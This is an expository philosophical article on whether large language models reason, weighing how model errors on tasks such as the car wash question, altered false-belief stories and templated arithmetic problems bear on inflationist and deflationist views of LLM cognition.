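# Deflationist and Inflationist Readings of LLM Cognition: When Errors Count Against Reasoning

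## The dispute and its terms

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. LLMs now do many things that would count as reasoning if a person did them, and philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether they count as reasoning when an LLM does them. Inflationists think that at least some descriptions of LLMs in mental terms are correct. Deflationists deny this, either for all such descriptions or for a particular one, such as "it reasons". Much of the argument is about mistakes, because LLMs fail at some tasks that look far easier than the ones they can do.

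Two cases from 2026 show how wide the gap can be. That summer OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In one of these problems, every pair of points in a set is joined by a line, and each line is given one of *k* colours. If there are enough points, three of them must form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour, however the lines are coloured. For two colours, six points are enough. The open question was how fast the number of points needed grows with *k*, and the proof shows that it grows faster than exponentially. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he "didn't necessarily expect" to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

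The easy case comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary questions from Google DeepMind. The task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four, but several models from more than one company got it wrong.

The miscounted mugs and the proof may come from different models, but a single line of models shows much the same contrast. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on the DeepMind test. The test groups its 544 questions into families of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra answered every question correctly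 in just over 92% of the families, so even the top-scoring model made at least one error in about one family in thirteen.

Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, so their test overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Even on these questions, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may well match most people's experience of the newest models, but it is a little too strong as a claim about all of them.

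A model that miscounts a mug because it misread the picture may still be reasoning well about what it took the picture to show, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on the DeepMind test. A cleaner, older example spread from a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) points out that they should drive because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on this question and two similar ones. Six of the seven preferred walking under every wording of the car wash question, and across the three scenarios those six got 9 prompts right out of 108. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 right out of 18.

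### What a language model is

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence, and runs again on the longer sequence.

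These probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words of it. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nearly all LLMs use a type of network called a transformer, in which an operation called attention updates the representation of each token with information from other tokens. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can link "it" to the class rather than the student.

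*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates the training with a toy version. Bhatia sets out to teach a language model the sliding-tile puzzle in which the player arranges fifteen tiles in order on a four-by-four grid. He invents a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each "sentence" is a solved puzzle. The first 16 symbols give the starting position, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and the full stop marks the solution. A model that predicts the next symbol in such a sentence is therefore choosing a move. If it can do so for any scrambled grid, Bhatia suggests, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle, though a deflationist would want to know how it does so.

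Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, a stage called posttraining. They fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers. For recent models, they also use reinforcement learning that rewards successful outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems.

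One product of this later training is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Everything the model writes becomes part of the sequence from which it predicts the next token, so it can use a result from early in the trace in later steps. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped a good deal on text and symbolic questions and much less on visual ones.

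### Inflationism and deflationism

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in *Deflating Deflationism*. Inflationism is the view that at least some ascriptions of mentality to LLMs are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism is the denial of that view. An ascription of mentality is a claim that a system has a given mental state or capacity, such as a belief or the ability to reason.

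Inflationism in this sense is a modest thesis. Stefano Palminteri and Giada Pistilli use "inflationary" differently, for the habit of crediting LLMs with higher-order cognition too easily, often by inferring general intelligence or consciousness from their fluency. An inflationist in Grzankowski and colleagues' sense can reject that habit and still hold that an LLM believes Paris is in France.

Few people defend either view about all of cognition. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for deflationism about the understanding of meaning in 2020, and Anders Søgaard defended the opposite view in 2023. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, however, defend inflationism about AI cognition broadly, though they stay neutral on consciousness. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge comes close to a general denial when he says that an LLM "does not think or consider", a remark that Shevlin (2026) quotes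 in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* as typical of popular discussion. Millière and Buckner cite Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and Karthik Valmeekam among the critics who give a deflationary account of what LLMs can do, based on memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Shallow pattern matching means producing answers from surface resemblance to training examples, without a general procedure that works the same way whatever the inputs are about.

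General inflationism is true if a single ascription is correct, whereas general deflationism requires every ascription to be wrong, which no list of errors in one capacity can show. Even if the car wash answers proved that some model cannot reason about practical requirements, the model could still know that car washes clean cars. To conclude that it lacks this knowledge too, a deflationist would need a further premise, for example that nothing can know anything unless it can also reason well about what follows. Some philosophers accept premises like that, but they have to argue for them on grounds other than the errors.

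Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, chiefly about beliefs, desires and knowledge, because plausible accounts of these states require relatively little of a system. They put "rational deliberation" in a more demanding group, along with consciousness and moral agency. So a reader could accept their case about belief and still doubt that any LLM reasons. Whether errors undermine an ascription should therefore be considered separately for each capacity.

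Deflationists and inflationists have more in common about any one capacity than their rhetoric suggests. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that few "hard-nosed deflationists" would treat every departure from human patterns of success and failure as ruling out a capacity, while even "permissive inflationists" should grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors is strong evidence against ascribing it. Both concessions are hard to refuse. People forget, miscount and fall for trick questions, and they don't all do so in the same places, so a standard that tolerated no departures would disqualify most human reasoners. An inflationist who let no error count would be defending an untestable claim.

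In the disputed cases, which lie between these extremes, an LLM makes mistakes unlike a person's on some tasks but does as well as people, or better, on others. The conclusion depends partly on how specifically one defines the capacity, an issue Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem.

### Competence, performance and error profiles

Competence is a system's capacity to meet the standard of success for a kind of task under ideal conditions. Performance is how well its actual behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. The distinction is Noam Chomsky's. For example, a tired accountant who gets a sum wrong still knows how to add. Grzankowski and colleagues also identify competence with the internal representations and inferences behind the behaviour. Deflationists doubt that LLMs have such representations or inferences, so the first definition is more neutral and a safer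 starting point.

Performance is evidence of competence, but Millière and Buckner stress that it can mislead in both directions. A model may succeed without the competence because its training data included the test questions or close variants, or because a superficial cue correlates with the right answer. It may also fail despite having the competence because of an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure that the test is not meant to measure. The usual example is counting the letters in a word, because a model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens has no direct access to the letters.

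The DeepMind results show how hard it can be to tell these apart. The top five models reach 100% if one success in four tries is enough, but average 85.8% if every answer in a family has to be right. For many of the questions, the difference probably reflects competence that performance does not always reveal. But the answer to the mug question is a small whole number, so four guesses will often include it.

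A success rate also leaves out most of a system's error profile, which is the whole pattern of its successes and failures, including how often it fails, on which items, in what way and how regularly. Two pupils might each get 5% of their additions wrong, one through scattered slips and the other by missing every sum that requires carrying a digit twice, and no others. The first pupil seems able to add but sometimes careless, while the second seems to be missing a step of the method.

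The car wash experiment illustrates what can be learned from the pattern of a model's answers. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance to the car wash and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible basis for the choice. A model that grasped the need for the car would say "drive" at any distance, but none of the seven models did. Their preference moved from walking to driving as the distance grew, along a curve similar to the one for the coffee shop, and mentioning the car wash only shifted that curve some way towards driving. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, which mostly gave the right answer but seems to have reached it by weighing the same things as the other models.

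Two kinds of error profile matter most to the dispute. A catastrophic error profile is a pattern of failure so wide or disordered that the ascription no longer explains even the successes. If someone gets a fifth of the answers right on a test with five options per question, we have no reason to credit them with knowledge, even of the answers they got right. A mixed error profile combines performance at or above human level with errors that people would not make. A system that could prove the theorem about coloured triangles but also advised walking to the car wash would have a mixed profile.

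### Errors, training and mechanism

Deflationists argue in two different ways. Some start from errors, and their central argument is the robustness argument, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy. When a model fails on further or altered tasks, these deflationists infer that it is less likely to have the capacity its earlier success suggested. Others start from how developers trained the model or how it works inside. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy, from the Greek for "cause", and distinguish two forms. In the first, deflationists argue that the causal story already explains the behaviour, so describing it as reasoning adds nothing. In the second, they argue that the model has the wrong kind of history or machinery for the mental description to apply at all.

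People often dismiss LLMs by saying that an LLM "only predicts the next token". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this style of dismissal "justaism", after the word "just". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that it usually doesn't specify which critical capacity the models supposedly lack. Millière and Buckner call the underlying inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out posttraining, which optimises the model for more than predicting text, and it treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake seems more serious, since it would apply even to a model with no posttraining. Predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic exercise, as Grzankowski and colleagues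 note, and a network might learn to do it by learning some logic.

For the same reason, the slogan does not by itself predict which errors a model will make. "Drive" and "walk" are both next-token predictions, and correct and botched proofs are both long runs of such predictions. Because the description fits every output equally well, no output counts for or against it. Deflationists sometimes reply that it predicts that success will collapse when someone changes the details of a task. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction belongs to a different hypothesis, that the model relies on shallow pattern matching. Next-token training is compatible with both that hypothesis and the hypothesis that the model has learned a general procedure.

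More specific facts about a model's construction can better predict where it will fail. Knowing how a model splits text into tokens, for example, gives a reason to expect trouble with spelling. Millière and Buckner also mention results from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires, that set provable limits on what a transformer can compute under given constraints. Researchers can test for the failures that such facts predict. But if a deflationist holds that a system with an LLM's history could not reason however well it performed, the car wash and coffee mug examples are no evidence for that view, because it is also compatible with a perfect score on every test.

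## What reasoning is, and which errors each account tolerates

Whether a wrong answer counts against the claim that a model reasons depends on what reasoning is. Philosophers mostly agree about the clear cases. Someone who believes that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet, and who concludes that the streets are wet, has made an inference, while someone who thinks of rain and is reminded of a song has not. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two. Many use "inference" and "reasoning" interchangeably, as Millière and Buckner note, though some reserve "reasoning" for a more demanding notion.

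A pair of problems can show how four leading accounts differ. Suppose a model reads "If it rained last night, the streets are wet. It rained last night" and correctly concludes that the streets are wet. It then reads "If the florp is blick, the mivs are tesk. The florp is blick" and answers that nothing follows about the mivs. Both problems have the form logicians call modus ponens, in which "q" is inferred from "if p then q" and "p". Suppose too that the model is nearly always right on such problems when the words are familiar and usually wrong when they are invented.

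### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's account is the most demanding of the four. His Taking Condition states that inferring necessarily involves "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that fact. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, explains why epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, needs such a strong notion. People who infer a conclusion make the premises their reason for believing it. Their belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and they are responsible for how well they reasoned. They aren't responsible in this way for how well they digest food, because they don't directly control digestion.

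The taking need not be conscious. Boghossian grades inferences from 2.0, where the thinker explicitly asks what follows and knows the principle behind the step, down to 1.25, the quick inferences of children. He thinks the taking is tacit in the quick cases, like a practised user's grasp of how to unlock a phone. He insists on the taking because he sees no other way to separate inference from association. He imagines a gloomy person for whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always leads to the thought "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought triggers the second, but the person does not treat the fun as evidence of the suffering.

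This account is surprisingly tolerant of errors. Someone who commits a fallacy has still taken the premises to support the conclusion, though mistakenly. Errors count against reasoning only if they suggest that the thinker never based the conclusion on the premises. If a child gave the two answers in the example, the florp answer would be weak evidence that the child hadn't done so, because Boghossian allows that people can see that premises support a conclusion without knowing which principle makes them do so. The child may have drawn the rain conclusion properly and then been confused by the question about florps.

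Neither answer matters for an LLM, since Boghossian rules out "machine inferences" because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. A deflationist who adopts this account therefore can't treat the florp error as evidence against reasoning.

The taking condition is controversial even when applied to people. Boghossian himself raises the worry that if seeing that the premises support the conclusion required an inference, that inference would need its own taking, and nobody could ever begin. He answers that in basic cases people see the support by intuition. Wright (2012) would rather drop the condition, and Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, denies that a theory of inference has to satisfy it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot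 plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge we ordinarily think we have. If these critics are right, an LLM that does no such taking might still be able to infer.

### Rules that operate on structure

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, look for the difference in the machinery of thought instead of in the thinker's view of it. They define a bare inferential transition, or BIT. A move from state A to state B is a BIT if and only if:

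- A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does;
- the system's architecture has a built-in rule such that A fits the "if" part and B fits the "then" part because of how A and B are structured (logical words such as "if" and "not" count as structure here);
- no intervening factor is responsible for the move.

A sentence can be divided into meaningful parts only in certain ways. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words and phrases, not into "Bana" and "nas a", whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still depicts something. A rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, whenever the system has a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, it goes on to produce one that fits the "then" part. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, and the thinker doesn't have to approve of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician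 who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind still applies it. The definition doesn't seem to require the rule to be innate, so training could in principle build one into a neural network.

The condition "other things being equal" allows for many errors. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a wrong output a performance error if another system interrupted the normal process, or if the cause lies at a lower level, as with brain damage. Such errors do not count against the rule however common they are, so in their view a mind can have a rule that correctly describes only a small percentage of its transitions. They also leave open whether the built-in logic is a good one. Millière and Buckner describe the rules as "geared toward truth-preservation", but the original definition is looser. A system that always inferred "p" from "if p then q" and "q", whatever the subject, would seem to be inferring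 by a bad rule. It might have a better claim to reasoning than the model in the example, which is right only when the words are familiar.

The errors that do count against reasoning are those that depend on what a problem is about when nothing is interfering, because they suggest association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that distinguishes reasoning from association in people. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier for them to process. When the experimenters flashed "q" instead, "p" did not become easier to process, although participants had just read both parts of the sentence. A mere association between "p" and "q" would normally work in both directions.

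On this account, the florp answer has two possible explanations. The model may have no modus ponens rule, in which case it probably got from rain to wet streets by an association that did not need the "if" sentence. Or it may have the rule but never form a representation with the right structure for the rule to apply to, perhaps because it processes the invented words as typing errors to be corrected. Only a missing rule would count against reasoning, but the wrong answer alone does not show which explanation is correct.

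The account also changes how to interpret a wrong answer to the car wash question. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Everyday problems often leave out a premise like this, as the car wash question leaves out that the car has to be there. A model could apply modus ponens flawlessly and still advise walking because it never supplied the missing premise. That would be a serious failing in an adviser, but it would not show that the model cannot infer.

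### General procedures and specific contents

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation without requiring sentence-like parts or logic. A computational step is faithful to content if true inputs guarantee true outputs, or at least make them likely. It is content-specific if it is faithful "only because of the specific contents represented at input and output". A non-content-specific step is a general procedure that works the same way whatever its inputs are about.

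Inferring "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" is content-specific. The inference is usually safe, but only because of what dogs are like, and it doesn't help with parrots. By contrast, a system that uses a general procedure to infer "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" can also infer "Oleg is skittish" from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat".

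Shea contrasts two styles of computation without defining reasoning, but Millière and Buckner use the contrast to distinguish inference from association. As a test for inference, this contrast is more lenient than the definition of a BIT. One of Shea's examples is a system that learns video games by storing the situations it has met. It uses the same calculation every time to measure how similar a new situation is to each stored one, which is a general procedure but not a logical one.

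Whether a network passes the test also depends on the level of description. Every neural network multiplies and adds by the same rules whatever its input, so any network would pass at the level of arithmetic. Shea applies the distinction to patterns of activity across many units, because those patterns represent dogs or meerkats.

The florp answer matters more on this account than on the other three. If the step from rain to wet streets were general, it should also work for florps and mivs, so the failure is direct evidence that the step was content-specific. It is not proof, because the model may not have processed the invented sentences correctly, and people also reason less accurately about unfamiliar content. Shea thinks that human concepts are used in both kinds of step, so a content-specific answer to one problem does not show that a system lacks general procedures. Errors that start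 from a false premise, such as a misread picture, are irrelevant.

### A lower bound that includes animals

Accounts based on formal rules exclude much of what looks like reasoning in animals. Boghossian recounts a comparison by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A frog will swallow a lead pellet rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, and will do the same with the next pellets. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts the frog's repeated mistake against it, but takes the plover to be reasoning. Boghossian disagrees about the plover because he doubts that it could have chosen to do otherwise.

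In 2019 Cameron Buckner proposed a lower bound for inference that would include animals that behave flexibly. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar a situation is to others of a known kind, using mental maps or models and rules of thumb that suit its environment. It needs neither sentence-like thoughts nor strict logic. An LLM would meet this bound only if "generalizable structure-sensitive procedures" guided the changes in its internal states, rather than the LLM simply activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, also deny that inference requires language or explicitly following rules.

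By this standard, the florp answer hardly counts against the model. Florps and mivs resemble nothing the model knows, so a procedure that relies on similarity has little to compare them with. A failure with new arrangements of familiar things would count against it much more. If the model could conclude that the streets are wet but could not conclude, from premises of the same form, that the dog is barking, it would seem to have memorised the example about rain. Fallacies also count little against it if they come from a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary conditions.

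### How finely to define a capacity

A more demanding definition of reasoning therefore does not always make errors stronger evidence against it. The florp answer is irrelevant to whether an LLM reasons on Boghossian's account and nearly irrelevant on Buckner's, and it counts most against LLM reasoning on the two accounts in between. This complicates the specificity problem, the question of how finely to define a capacity and therefore which departures from human performance count against having it.

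Grzankowski and colleagues use belief to illustrate the problem. People tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. A very fine-grained definition would make that discomfort part of believing, so a system that changed its mind calmly would have no beliefs. A very coarse definition would attribute beliefs to anything that can make simple assertions or adjust its behaviour to the context, which could include a chess computer. The difficulty is deciding which features make a state a belief and which merely accompany belief in humans.

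Reasoning raises the same difficulty. A definition that required human biases could exclude a model for being too logical, while one that required only correct answers would include a lookup table. A conventional chess program is a harder case. It applies the same search procedure to every position, so it would count as reasoning if a general procedure were enough. It also plays better than any human, so errors can't be the reason to exclude it. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to add another requirement to the definition and explain why that requirement matters.

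Both sides can abuse this freedom. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a tendency, which Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have criticised, to treat any substantial difference between a human's method and an LLM's as evidence that the LLM's method isn't general, though an unfamiliar method can be general. Inflationists can pick a coarse definition because they already know that LLMs satisfy it. It helps to settle the definition before looking at how LLMs perform, and to choose one that explains something. Shea's contrast does this, because a general procedure would explain why success with Socrates goes together with success with the meerkat.

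### Modest inflationism and lean mental kinds

Grzankowski and colleagues think that ordinary usage can also help settle how narrow the definition should be. In their example, biologists overrule ordinary usage when they say kelp is not a plant, but usage still gives them a reason to identify plants with the whole group of green plants rather than a narrower branch of it. Similarly, the widespread talk of LLMs as believing and wanting things is some evidence about what "belief" and "desire" mean. Further facts can defeat this evidence, as they would for someone taken in by a very simple chatbot such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

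Grzankowski and colleagues' modest inflationism relies on this evidence only for states that have a plausible and undemanding account. For belief they use Jerry Fodor's account, on which believing that Paris is in France means having an internal state with that content that plays the causal role we ordinarily expect of a belief. They call such a state an "F-belief". Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or an emotional side, but they still regard F-belief as a lean mental kind, a real type of mental state with fewer features than its human counterpart.

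They consider the objection that this makes their view trivial. If "the model believes that Paris is in France" means only that the model meets Fodor's conditions, then any model that meets them has the belief by definition. They reply that the conditions pick out an objective kind, so a model that meets them has a genuinely mental property and does not merely satisfy a stipulation.

This answers part of the objection. Whether a model has internal states with the right content and causal role is a question of fact, and the answer could be no. But a deflationist could accept that LLMs have F-beliefs and deny that F-belief is mental, much as one can accept that a camera records a scene and deny that it sees anything. The claim that F-belief is a real kind does not settle this, because many real kinds are not mental.

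Even if the reply succeeds for belief, it needs further support to cover reasoning, because Grzankowski and colleagues think that the more demanding capacities, including rational deliberation, tend to presuppose a richly integrated cognitive architecture. An inflationist might answer that deliberation is only the most elaborate form of reasoning, and propose the BIT or Buckner's lower bound as a minimal kind of inference. This seems promising, but it requires evidence that the model's internal steps meet the proposed conditions, which popular ways of talking about LLMs cannot provide. Having beliefs would not be enough, since a system could hold both premises about the rain and never combine them.

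### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of this disagreement is about which notion of reasoning matters. Boghossian writes that it is "up to us to say what we're interested in", and stipulates that he means the notion relevant to rationality and responsibility. He grants that content-sensitive transitions may well account for what people are tempted to call inference in machines. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that BITs are what matter for cognitive science, but accept that a richer philosophical notion may require more. The two sides could agree on every fact about an LLM and still give opposite answers when asked whether it reasons.

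Which notion of reasoning to use depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to trust a model with unfamiliar problems needs to know whether the model's procedures are general, while a court deciding who is to blame for a bad conclusion needs something closer to Boghossian's notion.

These stipulations leave one philosophical disagreement unresolved. Boghossian claims that without an aim and a taking, nothing would distinguish an inference from an association of judgments. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that inferences and associations change in response to different things. Someone who learned that bananas are really red would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But if an experiment had led someone to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun, learning that the two are unrelated would not break the association.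 To weaken it, the person would have to repeatedly encounter one thought without the other. This seems to be a workable way to tell inference from association without a taking, though it does not explain why people are responsible for their inferences, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't claim that it does.

Two people who both adopt Shea's test can still disagree about the facts of the florps case. One may think that the model has no general procedure for modus ponens, and the other that it has one but the invented sentences did not trigger it. If the second person is right, telling the model that the strange words are deliberate should improve its answers.

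## The argument from failures on altered problems

A student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests, and the tutor concludes that the student understands arithmetic. The tutor then learns that the same student scores at chance on other teachers' tests. That would be a strange record for someone who understood arithmetic, so the tutor looks for another explanation. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions that the tutor had used before. Grzankowski and colleagues tell this story to introduce the robustness argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

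1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which having that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore lower our probability that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its success on any particular task.

The argument is strongest when the rival explanation accounts for both successes and failures. Memorised answers explain a student's good and bad marks, whereas understanding explains only the good ones. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gives a similar example of a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions like "3 × 7" correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Ullman thinks its average of over 99% is misleading, because a general method of multiplying would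 also work for larger numbers.

### What the premises claim

The first premise covers only tasks for which the capacity is enough, and Ullman's example shows how easily a task can require more. Many people who know how to multiply could not work out 213 × 261 in their heads, because they would lose track of the intermediate results, but they could do it on paper. If the machine had nowhere to write, its failure might likewise not show that it can't multiply.

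Someone who defends the machine in this way accepts the first premise but denies the second, arguing that multiplying large numbers without paper is not a task of the relevant type. People who blame a miscount of the letters in "strawberry" on the way the model splits up text make the same kind of argument. Many disputes about particular experiments are disputes about the second premise.

The word "robustly" causes a separate difficulty. It has to allow for slips, since people make them too. A single wrong answer is therefore compatible with having the capacity, and the deflationist needs a failure that recurs. A machine that got nearly every large product wrong would be a much better example than one that got a single product wrong.

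### How much a failure should count

The conclusion is only that the capacity is less probable than we thought. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the model has the capacity and $F$ the observed failure. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\neg C \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before the test, that the model is competent. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a competent model would fail divided by the probability that an incompetent one would. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, so the ratio is one third. Someone who started with even odds should move to odds of one to three, which lowers the probability of competence from 0.5 to 0.25.

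Someone who initially gave competence a probability of 0.9 should lower it only to 0.75, which still leaves competence more probable than not. A failure can therefore make a capacity less probable without making another explanation of the successes the better one. To that extent, the second half of the conclusion goes beyond what the premises support.

Denying the second premise means raising the top number in the ratio. If the task requires something besides the capacity, so that even a competent model would fail half the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capacity only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

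The formula also constrains the deflationist. With the original numbers, a pass would have raised the probability of competence from 0.5 to about 0.67. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) considers a rule that counts failures against a cognitive ability but never counts successes for it. Rushing objects that nobody can coherently expect the evidence to move their belief in the same direction whatever happens. In the example, a 0.4 chance of falling to 0.25 and a 0.6 chance of rising to 0.67 average out to the original 0.5.

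However, successes and failures need not count equally. A machine that had memorised its times tables would get "3 × 7" right just as often as one that could multiply, so even 100 such successes hardly help to tell them apart, but the failure on 213 × 261 does help. Ullman's advice that outlying failures should outweigh average success is therefore sound when the rival explanation predicts all the successes, but it isn't a good rule for every test. Failures can also be redundant, since ten with the same cause count for little more than one.

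### Altered stories about false beliefs

Ullman's own experiment concerned theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, want and feel. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had given such stories to several LLMs and concluded that the best did as well as nine-year-olds. In one, a bag full of popcorn has a label saying "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of". In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thought the cat was in the basket.

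Ullman gave the same model altered versions of both stories. Each alteration should change the answer for anyone who follows what the characters can see or know.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
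| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

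The content of GPT-3.5's wrong answers is more informative than their number, because in every case it gave the answer that would have been right for the unaltered story. A model that had learned how such stories usually turn out would make these errors, whereas random errors would sometimes produce other answers. Small features of the text also affected the model's answers. Ullman at first reported another wrong answer about the transparent bag, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model correctly continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn".

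It is less clear that theory of mind is enough to solve all eight. Ullman allows that the failure with the cat on the box may come from poor understanding of the scene, or of words like "on" and "in". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story bit by bit to find where models went wrong. They concluded that the models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This could be called a gap in common sense about containers, which would make the failure weak evidence about theory of mind. Ullman, however, counts understanding what others can see as part of theory of mind, and cites evidence that young children have this understanding. Both diagnoses describe the same mistake but differ in how broadly they define theory of mind.

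Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on the published ones. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and ran Claude both with and without a reasoning trace. On the ten stories for five of the alterations, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with a trace and 7 without one, while GPT-5 scored 8.5.

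On the other two alterations, transparent containers and objects placed on top of things, every score was zero except GPT-5's half marks on the transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's trace describes this as "a classic false belief task" and ends with the answer that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene, rather than treating the error as a repeat of GPT-3.5's mistake, which it resembles.

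Another problem is that the new story leaves out a detail in Ullman's version, which says that John looks around the room. Without it, a careful reader might take the question to be about where Adu will look first, before noticing the suitcase, so the zeros on this alteration are weak evidence. Ullman's transparent-box story leaves out this detail too, but GPT-3.5 still gave the wrong answer when Ullman added it.

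*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models differently, by requiring them to plan and act to influence what others believed. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points lower than the humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Models that do this well have clearly learned more than how one famous story ends.

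### Altered arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, applied the robustness argument to school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of more than 8,000 word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%, though OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 95%.

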